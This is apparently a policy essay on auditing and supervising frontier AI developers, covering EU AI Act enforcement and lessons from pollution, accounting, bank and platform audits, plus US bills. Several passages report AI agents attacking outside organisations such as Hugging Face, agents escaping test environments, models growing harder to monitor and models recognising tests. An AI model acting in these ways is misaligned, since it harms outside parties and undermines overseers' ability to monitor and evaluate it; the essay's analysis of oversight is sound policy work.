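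Independent evaluators also get some rights after the release. The company must give a number of them free access to the released model and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against them for their findings or, except in unusual cases, delay publication by more than 30 business days. These rights don't cover models the company uses only internally.

All of this is evaluation rather than audit, because the Code doesn't oblige any outsider to check whether the company kept the promises in its framework. The company checks that itself, at least once a year, and lists any breaches. The Code encourages internal audit by presuming that a company has divided responsibility for risk properly if it gives the job to a chief audit executive with a supporting team and meets some other conditions. External auditors are involved only "as appropriate".

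### What the AI Office can do to a company

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the AI Office's powers, which rise in steps. The Office can first demand documents and information from a company. If those aren't enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can get access to the model through the company's servers, and even to its source code. The Office can then require the company to obey the Act, reduce a risk, restrict sales, or withdraw the model from the European market.

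In the virology case, the AI Office might first ask for the test records. If they looked inadequate, it could send a virologist to put new questions to the model. If the model answered too many of them, the AI Office could open what the Act calls a structured dialogue, in which the company might offer to strengthen its filter. The Commission could make that offer legally binding and close the matter, or order changes if the offer was too weak.

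Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, far above California's $1 million per violation. For a company with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum is €15 million, so a start-up that gave its model away in Europe could still face a serious fine.

A regulation the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 sets the procedure for evaluations and fines. It covers companies' rights of defence, access to the case file and the protection of confidential information, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

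### Since 2 August

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August, as scheduled. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and later, but kept the date for general-purpose models. The AI Office also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model.

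On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their heavier duties. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies received requests, mostly about safety and copyright, and that the Commission didn't name them. A request can lead to a formal investigation but doesn't start one.

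In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission went on to ask in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By late November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the AI Office still seemed to be gathering information.

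Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. This may exclude the unreleased OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. The Code applies to risks during development, but a voluntary code can't extend the law behind it. If the companies' lawyers win this argument, the AI Office would have weaker powers over internal models while those models are causing some of the worst incidents.

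### Signatories and the rest

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, according to the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and DeepSeek aren't on the list, although Meta later signed the White House accord.

Meta has the same duties under the Act as companies that signed the Code, but it has to show in some other way that it meets them. The Commission expects non-signatories to explain their measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines warning that non-signatories may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office understands less about what they do. Signatories "benefit from increased trust", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They also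 sit on a joint taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently.

This arrangement is fair as long as the AI Office's trust in signatories depends on what they report. Signing by itself takes no effort, so a signatory whose reports contain little detail should get as many questions as Meta does.

### The case for regular contact

Companies had to obey the rules from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. During that year, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which companies explained how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as the "first tool of choice", with the formal powers in reserve.

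The main argument for regular contact with developers is that a regulator that first hears of a company's problems during a crisis has to learn the technology, the people and the facts all at once. The incidents of July 2026 are modest evidence for this. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their agents' attacks before the public knew, according to officials quoted in a report carried by Euronext, a stock exchange operator. The officials could start asking questions immediately, though the warning came too late to prevent anything.

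The model reports can give earlier warning. A company that expects to reach its next danger tier within a year has to tell the AI Office, and a regulator with several such forecasts can find a virologist or alert a health ministry before the model exists. The AI Office can also compare companies, which do not see their rivals' unredacted reports. If two of them report that their agents have escaped from test environments, it can ask the others whether they use the same kind of environment.

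Companies benefit too, because they can raise a problem before it becomes a breach. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI could have asked a regulator before the launch about the ambiguous wording in its framework. The answer might have been unwelcome, but it would have caused OpenAI less trouble then than after the launch.

Contact works better when the regulator can compel answers. Landauro (2026) reported in *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* that OpenAI was offering the Commission access to a new model in May 2026, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no discussion of access. Anthropic's Mythos was the model that worried officials most at the time, but the Commission's enforcement powers were still three months away, and until then it depended on Anthropic's goodwill. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,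 a Commission spokesman said it would make sure it got access, if needed, once those powers began.

### Forty people

The most practical objection is that the AI Office doesn't have enough experts to make good use of what it receives. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that in June 2026 the office employed more than 140 people, just over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). If those 40 divided their time equally among Meta and the seven well-known signatories above, each company would get the equivalent of five people. METR has six people at Anthropic alone, and they don't also have to run a legal process.

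The AI Office has difficulty hiring more staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in autumn 2025, found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Applicants must be EU citizens, and some took other jobs after waiting months for an answer. The post of lead scientific adviser was still empty, though applications had closed in December 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute, which can pay more and hire people of almost any nationality, had about 250 staff. At least two people had left the AI Office to join it in 2025.

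The position has since improved a little. The AI Office now has its scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and a panel of 60 independent experts. It can appoint outside experts for an evaluation, and the Code requires companies to arrange much of the testing. But someone still has to notice which reports deserve a closer look. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. One member of the European Parliament wanted 200 in the safety and compliance units much sooner. Either figure looks more realistic than 40.

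Uuk reports that in November, Pour Demain and two other groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. This seems to be the biggest weakness of the European system. The AI Office has the right to verify almost anything, but with its present staff it will have to accept most of what companies report without checking it.

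### Slow, or too friendly?

A regulator can also be too slow for the industry it supervises. The AI Office's questions about the July attack had been going on for longer than the roughly 110 days that usually separate major new models. Some of the delay is necessary for fairness, because a company facing a fine of hundreds of millions of euros should be able to see the evidence and reply. The usual remedy is informal contact, since an official who already knows the right engineer can get an answer in an afternoon. The AI Office can then keep the slower procedure for cases where the answer is inadequate or never comes.

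But informal contact brings the risk of capture, in which a regulator gradually adopts the companies' view of things. Its officials depend on the companies for explanations, may have worked for them, and may hope to work for them later. The first round of formal requests gives some grounds for concern. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the requests hadn't gone to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. That may have been efficient, since there is little point in requesting documents the Commission already has, but it also means that a company could avoid a formal request by talking to the Commission informally. A formal request leaves a record, and the company risks a fine for a misleading answer, so it is more useful than an informal meeting if the company turns out to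 have hidden something.

The autumn requests are evidence against capture. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code, briefed officials early and volunteered documents, and the AI Office still decided the documents weren't good enough. Christoph suggests another test, whether the first structured dialogues end in binding commitments or vague assurances. The public can apply that test only if the Commission publishes the outcomes. The Commission could also rotate the officials who deal with each company, and send every provider of a model with systemic risk the same formal questions once a year, however well the two sides get on.

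### What companies will put in writing

Regular reporting may also make companies careful about what they write. An engineer who knows that a regulator could read an internal memo may phone a colleague instead, and lawyers may rewrite a frank risk assessment to remove anything that could be used against the company. The AI Office would then receive more documents but learn less from them, and the company's own directors would not see the frank assessment either.

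The Code has some protections against this. Reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", EU confidentiality rules cover what companies submit, and the AI Office accepts that plans may change. These should reassure a company that fears a leak or a change of schedule, but they are less reassuring to one that has broken the rules, because the Commission could still use an honest report as evidence for a fine. The Commission could help by reducing fines for faults that companies promptly reported.

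The Code also makes it harder for companies to withhold information. They must record the key decisions in their risk assessments and produce those records on request, so they would have to explain any missing record. The raw evidence is probably the better safeguard, because a company's lawyer can soften a paragraph about the virology test, while changing five randomly drawn transcripts would be fraud.

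## What audits and supervisors have achieved in other industries

The EU's supervision of AI companies is too new to have much of a record. Other industries have had auditors and supervisors for decades, and researchers and governments have sometimes measured how well they worked. The most useful records for frontier AI come from pollution audits in India, audits of American companies' accounts, the supervision of a failed American bank, and the EU's audits of large online platforms.

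### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 a court there ordered highly polluting plants to undergo a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured the pollution from its chimneys and drains, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

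On paper, the audit system had strong safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could serve a plant for more than three consecutive years, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Yet *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reported that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant would cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

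Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, picked about half at random, and changed four things for those plants:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, not from the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
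- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of the readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. The readings for soot and dust from boilers were especially inaccurate. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit and placed most of the readings just below it, but repeat checks found 59 percent of plants over the limit.

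Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't hired it. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't fully explain the improvement.

The plants also polluted less, by 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. (J-PAL is a research network to which the study's four researchers belong.) Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants and from water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues think this is because of how the regulator punished violations. It saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly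 over it had little to fear from an honest report.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so the effect of each one is unknown. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with repeat checks. Without checks on the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent numbers. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, since the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when it began, but the researchers didn't randomise that part.

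The study also lasted only two years, and the people who repeated the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software so that neither officials nor plants can pick the auditor. India's national rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random. But under those rules, if an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, and nobody has to publish the audits, according to *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis by two law students in Law and Other Things. It argues that an audit carries little weight if an official can overrule it.

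The failure of the old safeguards is the most worrying part of this record for frontier AI. Gujarat had accreditation, rotation and the threat of losing a licence, all commonly proposed for AI auditors, yet 29 percent of the readings were false passes. Repeat checks look easier to copy. A second team could rerun a fifth of the virology questions on the same saved version of the model, without telling the first team which fifth. That would catch invented or careless results, although both teams could get misleading results from a model that recognises tests.

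Regulators in Gujarat also had advantages that AI regulators lack. The legal limit for soot and dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and anyone with the right equipment could measure it. Nobody has set a comparable limit for how much a model may help with a pathogen. Assigning a new auditor every year would be wasteful at an AI company, where each auditor might need months to learn the systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings.

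An experiment like this would be almost useless with so few frontier developers. Suppose a regulator randomly assigned auditors to three of the six companies in the White House accord and let the other three choose their own. Even the clearest possible result, in which all three companies with assigned auditors did better than the other three, would happen by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to pick three companies out of six.

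The drop in pollution also depended on a regulator that read the reports and could shut a plant down. The White House accord has no such regulator, so even accurate audit reports might not make anyone safer.

### Company accounts after Enron

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for auditing the company in 2000 and another $27 million for other work. Disputing Enron's accounts could have cost it both fees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act limited the other work auditors can do for companies they audit and took the choice of auditor away from managers, but companies still pay their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require this.

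The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the regulator that checks auditors' work, inspects firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors pick some audits and look for Part I.A deficiencies, cases where the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The table shows how often they found one, with figures from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* and Accounting Today's *PCAOB sees improvements in largest audit firms*. The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

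| Inspection year | Big Four audits with a deficiency | All inspected audits with a deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 39% |

These rates probably overstate the problem, though they look high for a profession with detailed standards and a century of practice. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is likely to be lower. A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* notes that only one of the 312 audits the board reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. However, the center represents the audit firms, and its figure leaves out any errors that nobody found. Where the accounts were right, an auditor without enough evidence may just have been lucky.

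In the PCAOB's 2025 inspections, the share of inspected Big Four audits found deficient fell to 8 percent. EY's rate fell from 37 percent to 28 and then to 5 in two years, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, also improved, but about a third of their inspected audits were still deficient. The rate was 66 percent for audits of brokerage firms, which the PCAOB inspects under a separate programme, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

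George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the board for 12 years, doubts that the audits improved that much. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that earlier trends would have given a rate of 14 to 17 percent, and that the odds of such a large fall by chance were about 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile, the SEC, which oversees the board, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can contest draft findings in private before the board publishes anything. The four reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board to drop findings, but admits that this is speculation. Inspectors might also have picked easier audits.

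The public can't settle the question because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections secret. But an audit firm may show them to its own clients, so Kramer suggests that each client's audit committee ask what changed between the draft and the final report. The board committees in the White House accord could ask their AI auditors the same thing at no cost.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that somebody inspect AI auditors, and the American record on financial audits gives this decent support. Even experienced accountants often sign opinions without enough evidence, and AI auditors will have less experience and vaguer standards. The record also suggests caution about who controls the inspectors, because a new administration can weaken an inspection board without repealing any law. If inspectors then report fewer problems, outsiders may be unable to tell whether audits have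 improved or inspections have become more lenient.

The percentages themselves wouldn't be much use in AI. Inspectors looked at 256 Big Four audits in 2025, but if each of the six companies in the accord had one audit a year, a single bad one would move the rate by 17 points. An AI board would therefore have to publish its findings audit by audit. It would also be harder to learn which audits were wrong. False accounts tend to be discovered eventually, because a company that has invented its profits runs short of cash. If an auditor wrongly approves a virology test, nobody may find out unless someone uses the model to make a pathogen.

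### Silicon Valley Bank

Anthropic has compared METR's staff in its offices to bank examiners. Examiners oversaw Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed on 10 March 2023, in the third-largest bank failure in American history. The bank held large, mostly uninsured deposits from technology companies and their investors, and had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Depositors panicked and withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank couldn't raise enough cash.

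The bank's supervisors had noticed much of this. Seven weeks after the collapse, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own work. The Fed blamed the bank's directors and managers first, but concluded that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and hadn't done enough about the weaknesses they found. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, meaning faults that supervisors had told it to fix.

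| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Rated the bank's management satisfactory |
| November 2021 | Reported six faults in its planning for a shortage of cash, and considered a downgrade but decided they lacked support for one |
| May 2022 | Reported that the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit were all inadequate |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank and began planning a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement |
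| November 2022 | Told the bank that its interest-rate simulations were unreliable |
| March 2023 | Were still drafting the memorandum when the bank failed |

Sixteen months passed between the November 2021 letter and the collapse. According to the Federal Reserve, several things slowed the supervisors down. A new team had taken over as the bank grew, and it was reluctant to overturn a satisfactory rating only a few months old. Staff also felt pressure to avoid burdening banks and to gather more evidence before acting, though no written policy told them to. Between 2016 and 2022, the number of supervisors fell by 3 percent while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent. In some examinations, one person had to cover several kinds of risk in two or three weeks.

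The bank also found a way to look safer without becoming safer. In April 2022 it changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their money in the bank, which made its interest-rate risk look smaller. That October, after its stress test had shown a shortfall of about $18 billion, it changed other assumptions and cut the amount of cash it supposedly needed by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about the October changes and planned to look at them the following year. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* puts it plainly: the bank changed assumptions "rather than the balance sheet". (SVBFG was the bank's parent company.)

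The bank's internal auditors had reported problems with its interest-rate models as early as December 2020, but they didn't have enough standing inside the company to get the problems fixed. The same could happen at an AI company that sets up an internal audit team to meet the accord's deadline but gives it little authority.

In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), one witness argued that the supervisors were "plenty assertive", but about processes and not about the risks that caused the bank to fail. The list of open findings gives this some support. Twenty of the 31 concerned governance and controls, including several about who could log in to which computer systems. Only one was about interest-rate models, and supervisors had put off a full examination of interest-rate risk until late 2023. The supervisors may also have been too timid, since they moved slowly on the six cash-planning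 faults, which did matter.

An obvious weakness of the first review is that the Federal Reserve was judging itself. Michelle Bowman, now its head of supervision, has hired an outside firm to do another, but that review has drawn similar objections. A June 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website alleges that the firm has a significant conflict of interest, and American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reported doubts about the review's neutrality.

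Much of this could happen at an AI company. Managers who move a virology threshold a week before a release are doing what the bank did when it changed its assumptions. A supervisor could guard against this by making the company report its results under both the old and new methods until somebody has approved the change. It could also decide in advance what happens if a serious fault stays open too long. For example, the company might have to stop expanding access to the model after 90 days. The restriction would then apply by default, and officials would need a reason to waive it. Such a rule would sometimes penalise a company for a fault that turned out to be harmless, but at Silicon Valley Bank, failing to act on serious faults was much more expensive.

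Speed matters even more in AI. If a major new model appears about every 110 days, a regulator that took 16 months to act would be four models behind. Bank supervisors had the power to give orders. They also had advantages that an AI supervisor would lack, such as standard measures of cash and capital, and many similar banks to compare. They still acted too late, so the case for AI supervision can't rest on access and legal powers alone.

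### The EU's audits of online platforms

The closest precedent for frontier AI audits is probably the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. The audited companies are few and very large, the law is new, and the auditors had to develop their methods while doing the audits.

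Under the EU's Digital Services Act, each company chooses its auditor and pays for the audit. The detailed rules also require the company to check that its auditor is capable and independent, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. Regulators receive the full findings, and the company publishes a version of the report. In these respects, the public gets far more than it does under the White House accord.

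In the first round of audits, which the companies published in late 2024, auditors gave 18 of the 19 services a negative report, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. This is probably the best evidence that an auditor can criticise the company that pays it.

It is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because failing one obligation can be enough to make the overall opinion negative, and auditors checked the services against 178 of them, by the count in Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. Suppose that all 178 applied to a fairly careful platform, and that it had a 99 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the rest. Its chance of meeting all of them would be

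0.99^178 ≈ 0.17, or 17 percent.

Such a platform would get a negative opinion about five times in six. To judge whether a platform is dangerous, a reader has to look at which obligations it failed and how badly.

The auditors were less willing to judge how well platforms had met the law's requirement to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children's health. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticised gaps in what auditors covered and their reluctance to interpret the law or assess these risks in depth, especially the risks from systems that recommend posts and videos. Some audit reports relied on compliance benchmarks that the platform had defined. Even simpler claims were difficult to check. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined how auditors of all 19 services verified the companies' transparency data and found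 significant problems.

Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* was more positive, calling the reports a step forward and the most comprehensive independent analysis of these platforms so far. Both views are reasonable. The public had no such reports before 2024, and a disappointing audit, if published, at least lets critics explain what the next one should cover.

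By the second round, in late 2025, the audits covered 23 services, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation, meaning how platforms remove or restrict posts, while regulators, according to KPMG, were concentrating on systemic risk.

X, Elon Musk's social network, replaced its first auditor, FTI Consulting, with BDO. FTI had been more critical than most auditors, and had found against X even on matters that the European Commission was already investigating. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025) describes the change as a substitute for acting on FTI's recommendations, and questions how seriously the Commission takes the audits. A company can have good reasons to change auditors, and the change alone doesn't show that BDO was more lenient,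 but nothing in the arrangement stopped X from looking for a more lenient firm.

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the same law. The fine doesn't show that the audits led to enforcement, because the Commission had opened the case two years earlier, before any auditor had reported. The audits may still help officials decide where to look next. The Commission wrote in its rules that audit findings can "meaningfully inform" supervision, but a company can't tell from this what will happen if it ignores its auditor's advice.

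AI auditors would face the same temptation to stick to what they can easily check. Reporting that a developer's virology threshold is too high is much harder, and riskier for the auditor, than confirming that the developer published its safety framework and tested the model before release. If legislators want auditors to judge whether such thresholds are too high, the law will have to require this explicitly and give auditors a standard to apply. Otherwise the company will supply its own benchmark, as some platforms did.

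An auditor's mistakes are harder to catch when the audit covers an AI model that only the developer's staff can use. Journalists and researchers can look at what an online platform shows its users, so they can sometimes tell when an audit has missed something. They can't do this with an internal model, so if the auditor overlooks a problem, other outsiders may never get a chance to find it.

### Should a company pay its own auditor?

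In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor. There are good reasons for this. It seems fairer to charge the company that creates the risk than to charge taxpayers, and because the company knows its own systems, it has some idea of which experts could understand them.

The main argument for letting companies hire their own auditors is that auditors have a reputation to protect. Investors learn little from the approval of an auditor that approves everybody, so a company that wants to be believed should be willing to pay more for a strict one. Duflo and colleagues found some support for this even in Gujarat, where there were signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They also think reputation works better when a few large firms dominate the market, as in accounting, but add that recent American history shows it isn't enough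 without regulators.

Reputation keeps auditors honest only if their customers want the truth. Most plants in Gujarat wanted a report that would satisfy the regulator, and the cheapest auditor could provide one. An AI company that has to hire an auditor by 31 December, but doesn't have to show anyone the report, is in much the same position. It might want a serious audit anyway, because a disaster would ruin it, but the accord gives it no extra reason to want one.

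The conflict also seems to matter in credit ratings. Companies that sell bonds usually pay an agency to rate how safe the bonds are. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared one of these agencies with a rival paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by bond issuers probably had more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that an agency would still earn something if the client disliked its rating. That removes the most direct pressure, but the client can still hire another agency next time.

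Gujarat now uses roughly the system Brundage suggests for AI, in which companies pay for audits but don't choose the auditor. Plants pay a fixed price, and software assigns the auditor. The original experiment paid auditors from a central pool, so it didn't test this exact version, but a plant that can't choose its auditor, negotiate the fee or withhold it has lost most of its leverage over the auditor.

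Assigning auditors at random would be a poor fit for AI while so few organisations can do the work, because a draw might send a team with no biologists to judge a virology test. An independent body could instead choose from a short list of qualified teams. The developer would pay a fixed fee and could object to a team for a stated reason, such as a security problem or a tie to a rival. The body would also face pressure, as the trouble at the accounting board suggests, so it should publish the reasons for its choice.

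The appointment should also last several years, and the company should be unable to end it early without the independent body's agreement. The auditor would then have time to learn the systems and could write a harsh first report without losing the job. Under this rule, X would have had to justify replacing FTI to the independent body.

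## American proposals to make audits and oversight compulsory

No US federal law requires AI companies to hire an auditor or to accept one they didn't choose. The federal government has only a voluntary testing scheme, which President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026.

The order asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for 30 days before release. An earlier draft asked for 90, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump was due to sign a stronger version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes Trump as not wanting to "get in the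 way of" America's lead in AI.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the scheme covers. A model that was very good at virology but mediocre at hacking might therefore never be covered. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* promises the government "secure early access" to covered models. It doesn't mention test records, staff interviews or models a company keeps for internal use, all of which an auditor would want.

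The order gives the testers no power to stop a release, and it rules out any compulsory licence or clearance for AI models. If the NSA found an alarming ability, it could only warn the company. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme "voluntary in form", and the government may have more influence in practice than the order gives it. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It asserts that the administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", but gives no examples. If this is true, the United States already has a kind of pre-release control, without published rules or a right of appeal.

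### Three ways to write the law

The main frontier AI bill in Congress is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with two other Republicans and another Democrat. It grew out of their 269-page June draft, which also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill is 74 pages long and covers only frontier AI.

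The bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 has to start again.

Anthropic privately circulated its own draft bill to a small number of congressional offices. Politico published it on 16 October (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026) dates the last edit to 29 September, the day Anthropic signed the White House accord.

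| | FRONTIER Act | ARI's blueprint | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have audits | Developers above 10^26 operations, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers above 10^26 operations that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year | Developers above 10^25 operations, with a $500 million revenue test |
| Does the auditor need a licence? | Only to assess the very largest developers | Yes, a separate one for each kind of risk | No, evaluators register and certify themselves |
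| Who picks the auditor? | The developer | Government examiners do the work at first; later the developer picks one verifier and the government another | Apparently the developer, which may also pay |
| What can the regulator demand? | Licensed verifiers' full reports and evidence, and extra assessments at any time | Examinations, test results and quarterly filings on automated AI research | A report within 72 hours if an evaluator finds an imminent danger |
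| Who can block a model? | The Secretary of Commerce | Senior officials for 72 hours, and then a court | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| What happens to state law? | Congress overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | States can set stricter rules | Congress overrides much the same rules, and states can't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

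### Licensed verifiers, chosen by their clients

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of audit. Every large developer would have to hire an outsider each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The outsider would need relevant experience but not a licence. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an "independent verification organization", licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. That organization would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models that only the company's staff use.

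To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit its proposed methods and prove its independence from the AI industry. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so managers couldn't soften the findings before an official saw them. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any faults, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether those plans were adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish a redacted version. Federal and state officials could challenge redactions that seemed too broad.

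The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the fault and the company had ignored its advice. A company that withheld records from its verifier could be fined $1 million for each day of the violation.

The FRONTIER Act's weak point is that each developer would choose and pay its own verifier. Gujarat's pollution auditors were also licensed, but that didn't keep them honest while the plants they audited hired them. The bill gives some protection, because the Under Secretary could order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. But it doesn't stop a company from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one, so the Under Secretary would have to address that in the licensing rules.

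Anthropic's draft bill has the same problem, but without the licence. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The draft gives the Commerce Department no power to respond by setting standards for evaluators.

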